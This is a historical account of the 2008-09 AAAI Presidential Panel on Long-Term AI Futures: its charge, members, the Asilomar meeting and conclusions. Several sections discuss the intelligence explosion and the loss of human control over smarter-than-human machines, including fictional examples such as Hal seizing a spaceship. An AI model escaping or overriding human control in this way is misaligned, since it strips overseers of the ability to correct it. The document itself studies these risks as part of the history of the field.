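# How the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures Was Set Up and Convened

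## Fears about intelligent machines and Horvitz's reasons for a study, to July 2008

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a one-year study, in 2008 and 2009, of how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect society over the long run. Eric Horvitz commissioned it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Twenty-five people took part, including the chairs, and nearly all were established AI researchers. They split into three focus groups, talked for several months by phone and email, and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They discussed near-term issues, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability, as well as more remote ones, above all the chance that people might one day lose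 control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

The remote questions had come mostly from outside the field, and few AI researchers at the time thought they were urgent, but Horvitz asked a panel to consider them.

### AAAI and the two co-chairs

AAAI was founded in 1979 and was called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007. The nonprofit describes its purpose as advancing the scientific understanding of the mechanisms behind thought and intelligent behaviour, and of their embodiment in machines. Its conference is one of the field's main gatherings. Hedberg (2007) reported in the society's journal, *AI Magazine*, that the 2007 meeting in Vancouver drew 1,025 people and offered 256 technical papers.

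AAAI's members elect a president-elect, who then serves two years as president and remains an officer as past president. AAAI announced Horvitz's election on those terms, with his presidency to begin in 2007. Under AAAI's current bylaws, an executive council of officers, elected councillors and committee chairs manages the society's affairs and can appoint committees, and the president can call special meetings of the council. AAAI has no power over what researchers choose to work on, but a president who wants the field to think about a subject can ask colleagues to study it, as Horvitz did.

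Horvitz was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. Horvitz's presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, was among the invited talks at AAAI's conference in Chicago in July 2008. According to the biography attached to it, Horvitz's work centred on how a system should reason and act when it is uncertain and has limited computing power, and also included collaboration between people and computers. The interest in collaboration led to systems that had social effects of their own. Around 2009, Horvitz demonstrated one that asked patients about their symptoms and answered a mother whose child had diarrhoea with "Oh no, sorry to hear that." Selman, the other co-chair, was a computer scientist at Cornell who later gave talks about the intelligence explosion, the most radical idea on the panel's list.

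### The ideas from outside

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (July 2009), a blog post, reproduces the core of his argument. Good defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later worry has been about that condition.

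The argument relies heavily on its definition, under which such a machine designs machines better than people do. It leaves open how fast the improvements would come. One improvement sets off an explosion only if the next is not much harder to find. If each step takes more effort than the added intelligence can make up for, progress levels off. Some of the panel's members saw a gap of this kind. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), records their recommendation that researchers define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish several classes of it, so that technical work could show how likely each one was.

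Good was not quite the first to have this idea. The blog post quotes a history by the writer Damien Broderick, who traces it to a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for John von Neumann in 1958, and to science fiction stories of the 1960s. One of those stories, from 1966, was by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge later claimed that people would create intelligence greater than their own, and that change would then come so fast that the "human era will be ended". He called this point the singularity, which became the idea's popular name. Good had described the mechanism, but Vinge was chiefly concerned that people cannot predict a world shaped by minds greater than theirs.

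Two well-known technologists drew opposite conclusions about intelligent machines. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that intelligent robots, along with engineered organisms and molecular machines, might endanger humanity, and argued that scientists should give up some lines of research. Ray Kurzweil expected the same kind of machine to bring longer lives and great wealth. His book *The Singularity Is Near* had found a large readership, and a film of it was on the way. Horvitz and Selman took Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view, and observed that utopia and catastrophe both frighten people because both involve radical change and often a loss of control. Vinge, however, wrote in a comment printed with the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* that talk about the singularity is "only in part about avoiding disaster"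 and that most people would join in for happy reasons.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence convened the second annual Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported for *Reason* magazine that about 600 people attended. They considered the question in Bailey's title and whether a super-smart AI might turn the whole Earth, including its inhabitants, into computing material. Similar concerns had already reached AAAI. In 2005, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin submitted a paper to an AAAI symposium on machine ethics that called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, reasoned that people have to live with the competitive motives evolution gave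 them, but can choose the motives they build into a machine.

The public knew the subject through fiction. Films showed machines escaping control, and Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on one of them, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer Hal takes over a spaceship. Isaac Asimov's robot stories offered a remedy, a set of built-in laws under which a robot may not harm a person, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws were a plot device, and many of the stories are about how they go wrong. Horvitz and Selman nevertheless saw a similarity to real research on principles for guiding autonomous systems, some of which a reader of Asimov could take for a formal version of the laws. AAAI named Good, Vinge, Asimov and the films in the panel's charge, its written terms of reference, as part of the background that made a study worthwhile.

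### The mood inside the field

The machines AI researchers saw in 2007 and 2008 were more limited than the ones people feared. At the Vancouver conference, Hedberg reported, two professional poker players beat a program called Polaris by two sessions to one, with one draw. Robots competed in a scavenger hunt and, for the first time, could search the web for pictures of the objects before looking for them in the room. A robot dog trained to chase an orange ball left it to chase a student wearing orange tennis shoes. Horvitz, newly president, saw a trend toward combining separate abilities such as sensing, learning and reasoning in one system. "This is very hard," he told Hedberg, and he saw only "bits and pieces here and there".

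That remark bears on the central disagreement with the futurists. Good's argument concerns a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, but the field's successes were in what Hedberg's article calls "wedges" of expertise. AAAI's president had just described combining them as the hard part. Two years later, Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing" given earlier hopes. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that warnings of risk had come from outside AI and that researchers had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

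Researchers did see the use of AI growing quickly. The interim report describes an acceleration in real-world applications, some of them large-scale, a growing reliance on automation, and toolkits that would soon let developers with no research background use AI methods. Someone could therefore doubt the intelligence explosion entirely and still expect the field's effects on society to grow soon.

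### What Horvitz gave as reasons

The evidence for Horvitz's reasons consists of the panel's charge and two later statements, from 2009 and 2014. The charge is undated but describes the panel's work in the future tense, so it was probably written closest to the decision to set up the panel. In it, AAAI asked the panel to address "societal challenges and opportunities" and to consider early action that might improve long-term outcomes. The reason AAAI gave was that public discussion of AI had shown the value of more thought by researchers "as a scientific community".

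In July 2009, after the Asilomar meeting, Horvitz gave a more defensive account in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He described a sense that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" because of the "rising voice of the technorati" and people very worried about intelligent machines. He dated the change to the previous five to eight years and said that "technologists are replacing religion", with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. In making this comparison, Horvitz treated singularity talk as a cultural fact that needed a reply, and said little about whether Good's argument is sound. He did know the argument's history. A comment on the July 2009 blog post, attributed there to the *Times* reporter John Markoff, explains that Markoff's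 account of the singularity's origins came from his interview with Horvitz.

In the same article, Horvitz takes the risks more seriously than the Rapture remark suggests. He said the panel was looking for ways to guide research so that it improved society and did not move it toward a technological catastrophe. One possibility was to do some research in a high-security laboratory.

The later statement is from 2014, when Horvitz was setting the agenda for AI100, a long-running study at Stanford University that grew out of the panel. In the memo *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wrote of fears about loss of control: "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." He also asked whether such anxiety, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down AI research that would otherwise benefit people. The memo is weak evidence for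 what Horvitz thought in 2008, because he was writing about a new project at a time when, by Selman's account, many AI researchers had come to think that progress was speeding up. The evidence that public anxiety was a motive for the panel is stronger, because AAAI cited "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms" in the charge itself, but the worry that frightened people might stop the research appears only in 2014.

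### Three aims in one study

These statements suggest that Horvitz wanted to answer public alarm, protect the field's standing, and find real risks early. He never stated the second aim explicitly; it is an inference from the talk of having to make a statement and from the 2014 worry about a shutdown.

For near-term risks, the aims fit together well. Research on privacy, or on defences against malicious software that learns, would protect people and show the public that the field deals with its own problems. Horvitz wrote in his 2014 memo that studies could reduce anxiety about long-term risks too, either by showing that a feared outcome is infeasible or by offering guidance that makes it less likely. On this view, an honest inquiry serves the public whatever its result.

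The formula overlooks a third possible result, that nobody can tell. The panel ended up close to this position on the intelligence explosion. Its members suggested telling outsiders about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", while some of them wanted more research to define the phenomenon and estimate its probability. These positions are compatible. Horvitz, a specialist in decisions under uncertainty, would see nothing odd in funding research on an improbable event if it would be bad enough. But the two are hard to combine in a public message, because reassurance works best when experts sound sure, and the members who asked for research were admitting that the experts had not yet clearly defined the event they were reassuring people about.

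The audience is a second difficulty. Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who both served on the panel, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI". Researchers may speak more freely about risks among themselves, which helps the third aim. An internal discussion does less for the first aim, since people who distrust a field have little reason to accept its private assessment of itself.

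How AAAI as a body weighed any of this is unknown. No known council minutes or notice in *AI Magazine* record the decision. AAAI's news items from 2007 to about the middle of 2008 cover new fellows, conferences, a robot exhibition and a high-school science fair, but don't mention a panel. A brief announcement could have appeared in the magazine's society news column. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a six-page column in the winter 2008 issue under the name of Carol McKenna Hamilton, AAAI's executive director. Stone had won a seat on the executive council in the same election that made Horvitz president-elect, yet Grosz and Stone mention no council vote and credit the commission to Horvitz alone. Almost all the evidence for why the study came about is in the charge and in Horvitz's own accounts, which he gave after the panel had met.

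## The charge and the choice of members, 2008

AAAI published the charge, about a page of prose, on its website with the members' names. The copy on Horvitz's own site, AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, has the formal heading "Terms of Reference", but most of the text is missing and it includes a stray sentence about coronavirus vaccines.

### The five tasks

AAAI's charge began with "the nature and timing of potential AI successes". Members were to review expectations about machines that might match people "along a variety of dimensions" or outdo them in various respects. This standard is looser than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which beats every person at every intellectual activity. A chess program had beaten the world champion in 1997, so machines had already overtaken people along one dimension. The panel could consider other abilities one at a time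 without deciding whether a single machine would ever have them all. That made the task manageable for sceptics, but it also let them pass over the kind of machine that worried people most.

AI researchers had avoided forecasts of this sort. In 1996 a working group of 18 researchers, five of whom later joined the panel, met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to set directions for the field. Doyle, Dean and colleagues wrote in the group's report, *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, that predicting the results of the next generation of fundamental research "requires either bravery or foolishness". They instead listed challenges for future systems, such as coping with a messy world and having some understanding of themselves, and gave no dates. Twelve years later AAAI asked for at least a view on timing.

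The panel's second task was to assess how AI could disrupt society. AAAI gave the example of successes "in multiple realms and venues" that together lead to large social changes. Many narrow systems, each good at one job, could cause such changes without general intelligence if enough people came to rely on them.

AAAI asked the panel for "a review and response to concerns" about loss of control, and extended the task to the possibility of "foundational changes in the world". Members had to study the concerns and also answer the people who held them, which fits Horvitz's sense that the field had to make some sort of statement.

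A fourth task covered socioeconomic, legal and ethical issues, and changes in how people perceive machine intelligence and in relations between people and computers. AAAI gave no examples for this task, and the list was so broad that the panel was left to choose its own topics.

Finally, AAAI asked what people could do in advance to improve long-term outcomes, through "preparatory analysis, practices, or machinery". It mentioned guidelines for research and policies that would "constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. The panel only had to consider whether these would be worth having, not write them. "Policies" could mean rules that an institution adopts, but in AI research a policy is a rule by which a system chooses its actions, so AAAI may also have meant limits that engineers build into a machine.

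Grosz and Stone summarised the charge ten years later and changed its emphasis. They wrote that Horvitz had asked about the kinds of policies and guidelines "needed for autonomous systems", which assumes that some were needed. They also left out loss of control, although AAAI had given it more space than any other subject. Their list was a selection, introduced with "such issues as", but a reader relying on it alone would not know that an intelligence explosion was on the agenda.

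### Whether the charge prejudged the answer

AAAI wrote that the panel would address in its report "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". A critic could say that this wording prejudges the matter, since it calls the realities "potential" but does not qualify the myths. "Anxieties" describes the state of mind of the people who worry, not the hazard. The background that AAAI supplied has a similar slant. It attributes to Vinge an "inevitable march" towards the singularity, then moves on to popular films with "attention-catching plots" and to Asimov's stories. It omits Good's reasoning, so a sceptical member would have found no argument in the charge to answer.

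The rest of the paragraph supports a more open reading. AAAI asked for reflection on "the validity of such concerns by scientists and lay public", so it treated their validity as undecided and counted scientists among the worried. It also raised the idea of constraining autonomous systems, which would have little point if the fears were all myth. Horvitz's 2014 memo fits this reading, since he allowed that people would have to make some feared outcomes less likely.

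The open reading fits the charge as a whole better. The panel could have reported that loss of control was a grave danger without going beyond its terms. The word "anxieties" may have mattered more than "myths" because it affects what counts as fulfilling the charge. Experts can relieve an anxiety by explaining why they are calm, but reducing a risk requires changing how people build or use the machines. Volunteers working for a year could offer an explanation much more easily than they could bring about such a change.

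### The three focus groups

AAAI divided the panel into three focus groups and named a chair for each:

- David McAllester chaired "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines".
- Milind Tambe chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing".
- David Waltz chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges".

The groups do not match the tasks exactly. Tambe's group had timing in its title, but "pace" went to McAllester's group, along with loss of control and the research guidelines. Waltz's group got ethics and law, but no group's title mentions the socioeconomic issues that AAAI had listed with them.

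The subgroups' titles also changed. In July 2009, IJCAI's programme entry for the panel's first presentation, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), still gave Tambe's group its original subject. A month later, in AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman called the group the subgroup on "Shorter-Term Challenges". In slides introducing AI100, Grosz gave its subject as disruptive advances "Over the Short-term" and added "Longer-term" to the start of the title of McAllester's group. Horvitz used the same two names in a 2016 talk.

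The groups were originally divided by subject. Tambe's group was to ask which advances could be disruptive and when they might come, whether in five years or fifty. The later names divided the groups by time, with disruptive advances in the near term and people's concerns in the long term. Horvitz described the division that way in 2014, with one team on the near term and another on "more speculative long-term outcomes". None of the later titles covered the question of when a distant but disruptive advance might arrive. Perhaps Tambe's group narrowed its work over time, or perhaps the co-chairs found a clearer label for what it had done from the start. Neither Horvitz nor Selman explained the change.

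McAllester was an unusual choice to lead the review of public fears. He worked on machine learning and automated reasoning at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and his research on game-playing algorithms had influenced Deep Blue, the program that won the 1997 chess match. He also expected an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity*, a blog post by a theoretical computer scientist who knew him (Fortnow 2009), reports a conversation in which McAllester described two milestones. The first was a computer that people can easily talk to, and the second was an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the new version does the same. McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought the chain reaction could happen within a couple of decades and would "definitely happen eventually". In November 2009 he told the *Pittsburgh Tribune-Review* that the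 probability was 10 percent within 25 years and 90 percent within 75, and called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Both statements date from after the Asilomar meeting, so they don't prove what he thought when Horvitz picked him.

Tambe, of the University of Southern California, studied how teams of software agents work together. Waltz, of Columbia University, chaired the group on ethics and law. He was a former AAAI president who did research in computer vision and machine learning.

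### The twenty-five members

AAAI listed the members by name only. Most of them worked in several areas, so any grouping by field is rough.

| Main field | Members and their employers in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Systems of several interacting agents | Toru Ishida (Kyoto University, Japan), Sarit Kraus (Bar-Ilan University, Israel), David Parkes (Harvard), Peter Stone (University of Texas at Austin), Milind Tambe (University of Southern California), Michael Wellman (University of Michigan) |
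| Machine learning | Tom Dietterich (Oregon State University), David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon), Andrew Ng (Stanford), David Waltz (Columbia) |
| Planning and decisions under uncertainty | Craig Boutilier (University of Toronto, Canada), Greg Cooper (University of Pittsburgh), Tom Dean (Google), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft Research) |
| Logic, reasoning and constraints | Alan Mackworth (University of British Columbia, Canada), Sheila McIlraith (University of Toronto, Canada), Bart Selman (Cornell) |
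| Robotics | Diana Spears (University of Wyoming), Sebastian Thrun (Stanford), Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Language and information on the web | Oren Etzioni (University of Washington), Barbara Grosz (Harvard) |
| AI and law | Edwina Rissland (University of Massachusetts Amherst) |
| Cognitive science and philosophy | Margaret Boden (University of Sussex, United Kingdom) |

Nineteen of the 25 members worked in the United States, three in Canada, and one each in Britain, Israel and Japan. None worked in continental Europe, China or India. Only Horvitz and Dean worked mainly for a company. Harvard, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Toronto supplied two members each, together nearly a third of the panel.

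The members came from a wide range of technical fields. The largest group, researchers on interacting agents, suited the charge. They study what happens when several decision-makers, human or machine, have different information or aims. Parkes and Wellman used ideas from economics in that work, such as auction design. But the panel included no economist who studied jobs or wages, although AAAI had put socioeconomic issues on the agenda. It also had no computer security specialist, although it went on to discuss criminal uses of AI.

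Eight of the panel's members were president of AAAI at some point. Grosz, Waltz, Mitchell and Mackworth were four of the seven people who had led the society between 1993 and Horvitz's term. Horvitz was in office, and Veloso, Dietterich and Selman became president later. Their election shows that Horvitz chose from the group that AAAI's members also trusted to run the society.

Neither AAAI nor Horvitz published selection criteria, though in the interim report the co-chairs called the panelists "leading AI researchers" known for their contributions to theory and practice. There is no public list of people who declined, so Horvitz may have invited researchers who did not serve on the panel.

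### Members who had worked on safe behaviour

At least three members had already published on how to keep software agents from doing harm. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld, a colleague at the University of Washington, wrote a paper on Asimov's first law, subtitled "a call to arms". They asked how a programmer could define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it, and how an agent should act when its instructions conflict with avoiding harm. Their answer was partly to let users name conditions that an agent must leave undisturbed while it carries out a task. They also warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe. Tambe and David Pynadath published a reply in 2002.

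Spears, who earlier published as Gordon, worked on agents that learn. An agent that changes its own behaviour may start doing something its designers ruled out, and a full check after every change takes too long for an agent that has to act quickly. Gordon's 2000 paper *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* gives each agent a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, a list of situations and the permitted moves between them. A program first proves that the plan cannot break a stated constraint, and the agent then learns by making small changes to the plan. The paper proves that some kinds of change can never violate certain constraints, so they need no new check. For the others, it presents faster checks that re-examine only what the change could affect.

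This work gave the panel expertise on its last task, the policies that constrain autonomous systems. It is less helpful for an intelligence explosion, because Gordon's method requires a designer who can write the constraint down and a plan small enough for a program to check. Good was worried about a machine whose designs its makers might not be able to follow. Still, some members had taken safe behaviour seriously as a technical problem years before the study began.

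### Computer scientists or a mixed group

Accounts of the panel's make-up conflict. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman described "a group of thoughtful computer scientists". But according to the preface to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), Horvitz assembled AI experts "along with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy, and law". The preface's seven signatories should know, since they include Horvitz and three other members of the 2008 panel, Grosz, Mackworth and Mitchell.

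The later description of the panel depends on two members, Boden for cognitive science and philosophy and Rissland for law. Boden had studied medicine, philosophy and psychology and had written at length on the history of cognitive science. Rissland studied how lawyers argue from past cases and built programs that do something similar, but she was a computer scientist and her discipline was AI. The panel had no practising lawyer, no law professor with legal training and no one whose main subject was ethics.

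Waltz's group evidently felt the gap, since it ended its discussions by noting the value of "engaging ethicists, psychologists, and legal scholars". Outside the panel, Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, acknowledged that some members had commented on social challenges before, but found it interesting that nobody from the machine ethics community was at the event. They had a stake in the matter, having just published a book on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act morally. But their observation is correct, and AAAI knew of the community, having hosted a symposium on the subject in 2005. "Computer scientists" is therefore the more accurate description of the members, with Boden as the clear exception.

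### For and against a panel of insiders

The most obvious reason to ask AI researchers is their technical judgement. Good's argument depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, and people who build AI systems know from experience how improvements come about. They also know which safeguards an engineer could build into a system. A panel of philosophers and lawyers would have had to rely on others for much of this knowledge.

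The members' credibility with colleagues also mattered, because guidelines would work only if researchers chose to follow them. Researchers were more likely to listen to five people the society had already elected president than to its critics. Fortnow's reaction is a small example. He rejected the idea of a singularity and thought the *Times* article about the panel read like bad science fiction, but he described the participants as "many reasonable AI folks" and named four he knew, including a former boss. If Horvitz meant the study to be "largely field-internal", as Grosz and Stone put it, these were sensible people to choose.

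The same closeness weakens the panel's agreement as evidence, because 25 researchers who have served on the same committees and read the same papers do not form their views independently. Dean, Dietterich, Grosz, Selman and Wellman had all been in the 1996 group that Doyle and colleagues reported on, and Selman later recalled a general feeling that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Skill in building AI systems also differs from skill in predicting what the field will achieve decades later, as the 1996 group had in effect admitted.

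Members also had a stake in the outcome. Their grants, their students' careers and their freedom to choose projects might all suffer if the public came to see AI as dangerous. On the other hand, researchers can gain attention and money by making their work sound powerful. There is no sign that any member slanted an opinion for either reason. But readers outside the field had no way to check, and including a few members without such a stake would have made the panel's conclusions easier to trust.

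McAllester is a partial exception to the complaint that the panel had no advocate of the view it was reviewing. By July 2009 he thought an intelligence explosion was certain to happen eventually, and he chaired the group on pace, concerns and control, but he had not made a career of arguing for the idea. Vinge and Hibbard had been writing about superintelligent machines for years, and the Singularity Institute existed to study them, but none of the three had a seat. Members could read their work but could not question them about its weak points.

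Horvitz could have looked within AI research for people who disagreed in this way, and so kept the technical judgement that an insiders' panel was supposed to provide. Hibbard had submitted his paper on the motives of intelligent machines to AAAI's own symposium. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, wrote a comment for the 2012 reprint of AAAI's interim report. He traced the report's tone to the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. Arel thought one might come in the not so distant future, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and that simply dismissing human-level machine intelligence could prove a historic mistake.

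## From phone calls to Asilomar and the first public accounts, 2008–2009

The focus groups worked remotely until the meeting at Asilomar. The meeting was private, and the members first spoke about it publicly in July 2009.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2008 or autumn 2008 | The focus groups begin their discussions |
| 21–22 February 2009 | Members meet at Asilomar |
| 15 July 2009 | Eight members present the work at IJCAI in Pasadena, California |
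| 25 July 2009 | The New York Times publishes its article, which is on the front page the next day |
| 27 July 2009 | *New Scientist* publishes its article |
| August 2009 | Horvitz and Selman publish the interim report |
| 2012 | The book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprints the interim report |

### When the panel met and who came

The British weekly *New Scientist* reported in *Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?* (2009) that the calls began in mid-2008, but another account puts the start in autumn 2008. In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote only that "several months" of discussion preceded the meeting, which fits either date. Perhaps Horvitz commissioned the study in the summer and the groups began regular calls in the autumn, but no known record settles the question.

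The date of the meeting is clearer. The caption to a group photograph on AAAI's website gives 21–22 February 2009, a Saturday and Sunday. The *Times* gave 25 February, a Wednesday, and in 2016 AI100's standing committee wrote of a three-day meeting. The weekend is the most likely, since the caption is specific and most members were professors with classes to teach during the week. Three days could also be right if people arrived on the Friday, but the committee's account is not strong evidence, because only two of its members, Horvitz and Mitchell, are in the photograph. The *Times* may have confused the meeting with a famous conference of biologists at Asilomar in 1975, which ran from 24 to 27 February.

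The caption names 19 of the 25 members. The other six are Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth and Peter Stone. One of them could have come and missed the photograph, but AAAI called the people in it "attendees", so the six were probably absent. All three focus group chairs came, as did Boden and Rissland, the members with the closest ties to philosophy and law. But half the specialists in interacting agents were missing, and Boden was the only attendee from outside North America. Grosz and Stone, both missing, later wrote one of the main accounts of the panel's origins.

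Little is known about the discussions at Asilomar. AI100's committee recalled that the groups came together "to share and discuss their findings", so they had done much of their thinking before they arrived. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that proposed AI100's agenda, called Asilomar the "final gathering" and remembered general optimism about what AI would do for people. AAAI has not published an agenda or minutes, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much of the weekend was spent on the intelligence explosion, or whether the full meeting changed any focus group's conclusions.

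### The 1975 conference at the same site

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments until they understood the hazards better.

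About 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match safety measures to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. Low-risk work required only ordinary careful laboratory practice, while riskier work required sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations.

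Horvitz and Selman wrote in AAAI's interim report that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They acknowledged that the choice also symbolised scientists' social responsibility and their hope for a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". Selman later described the meeting as "modeled after" the 1975 meeting, which suggests a closer tie. The *Times* had reported before the interim report came out that the organisers evoked 1975 on purpose, so the co-chairs may have wanted to play down the comparison.

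Their main argument was that AI was a less urgent case than the biologists' had been. The biologists had a new and fast-moving technique and had already paused some of their research, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and no one had paused any work. Biologists could also list the experiments they feared and rank them by risk. The event that most alarmed the public about AI was an intelligence explosion, which some of the panel's own members thought researchers had yet to define properly. The biologists' funder could make their rules a condition of its grants, but AAAI had no such power over researchers. Reporters attended the 1975 sessions, while the AI researchers met in private.

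The co-chairs were right that a moratorium would have made little sense in 2009, because nobody could have said which experiments to stop. Lack of urgency is a weaker reason for having no guidelines, because the biologists acted before anyone had fallen ill, and the panel itself wanted defences against criminal uses of AI before there was evidence of a crime. Horvitz's remark to the *Times* about doing some research in a high-security laboratory is the closest anyone on the panel came in public to the biologists' containment rules, and the interim report does not include it.

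### An hour in Pasadena

The panel first presented its work to other researchers on Wednesday 15 July 2009, at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena, which AAAI co-sponsored. The session was scheduled for 2 to 3 p.m. Horvitz and Selman moderated, and the speakers were Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz.

McAllester was the only one of the three focus group chairs not on the programme. He may have been busy that day. Someone else had to present his group's work on the intelligence explosion, so the audience did not hear about it from the panel member most convinced that one would come.

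According to *New Scientist*, members told the conference that they all agreed human-level AI is possible in principle. Even that much was not common ground among computer scientists. In *The Singularity*, the blog post about McAllester's views, Fortnow objected that people have a self-awareness and a way of reasoning that no computer can match: "We are more than Turing machines." (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of what any computer can do.)

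In answer to the charge's question about timing, the members gave estimates for the arrival of human-level AI that ranged from 20 years to 1,000. That range was of little use for planning, because there is reason to start safety work at once if human-level AI may be 20 years away, but almost any preparation would be wasted if it is 1,000 years away. Horvitz and Selman left the estimates out of the interim report, so someone who read only that report would not know how widely the experts disagreed.

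### What the focus groups concluded

In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel shared "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI and expected it to do great good in health care, transport, education and science. They then discussed each of the three focus groups.

McAllester's group complained that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the more ordinary problems of putting AI to use. Overall, members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a singularity or a large-scale loss of control. But they agreed that researchers needed better methods for understanding and verifying a complex system's range of behavior, so that it would surprise people less often. This recommendation doesn't depend on beliefs about superintelligence, since a program that recommends drug doses can also behave in ways its makers didn't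 expect. The group also advised telling outsiders that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

The co-chairs gave little of that explanation themselves. The closest the interim report comes to a reason is its comment that progress in AI had been disappointingly slow. Five years later, Dietterich gave a more technical reason in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, although he did not rule it out. Systems that learn from experience fill up their memory, and few researchers were studying how a machine should forget. Dietterich had worked on CALO, a digital assistant funded by the US military's research agency, which could run for only about a week before its disks were full.

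A machine that has to stop after a week will not improve itself without limit, which is a good reason to be calm about systems like CALO. It is a weaker reply to Good, who argued that the machine would design a successor. A machine better than people at design might well solve the memory problem too.

Tambe's group looked at nearer-term problems. It wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy and on systems that work well alongside people. Such systems would need to pass control smoothly back and forth with a person and explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty.

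The group's most specific warning was about criminals and hostile governments. Its members imagined malicious software that collects information about a person from many sources, learns from it over a long period, and then secretly does harm. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack in 2009, and thought researchers should work on security, cryptography and detecting intruders before one happened. Dietterich later gave the example of malware that imitates a bank's customers on its website, according to GiveWell's notes.

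Waltz's group considered systems that make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as a patient's treatment or the targeting of weapons. It asked who should be liable when a system does costly damage that nobody foresaw, which is a hard legal question because liability often depends on what a maker could reasonably have foreseen. The group also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz's medical program, which told a worried mother it was sorry, was an early example.

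The interim report does not discuss jobs or wages, although AAAI's charge to the panel had included socioeconomic issues. AAAI had also asked whether research guidelines would be worth having, and the co-chairs recorded no answer.

### Disagreement inside the panel

Horvitz and Selman used the phrase "overall skepticism" but did not say how many members shared it or who did not. McAllester clearly disagreed with the majority on the subject his own group had studied. They may have differed partly over timing. A member could think an intelligence explosion inevitable but remote, whereas McAllester told Fortnow that it could happen within a couple of decades.

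McAllester also expected events to come in an unusual order. In Good's argument, a machine first surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and the explosion follows. In *The Singularity*, McAllester expects that computers will need the chain reaction of self-improvement before they can do everything people can. If he is right, the chain reaction could start in a machine that is still worse than people at many things, so researchers who see no human-level machine nearby cannot assume that an explosion is even further off. He thought people would notice the earlier milestone, easy conversation with computers, when automated help systems became genuinely helpful.

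Mitchell, a senior member, changed his mind in a different direction, towards greater concern. He told the *Times* that he had gone to Asilomar very optimistic about AI and thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about how much data others collect on people's private lives. This concern was near-term, and his remark does not show that he had come to expect a singularity.

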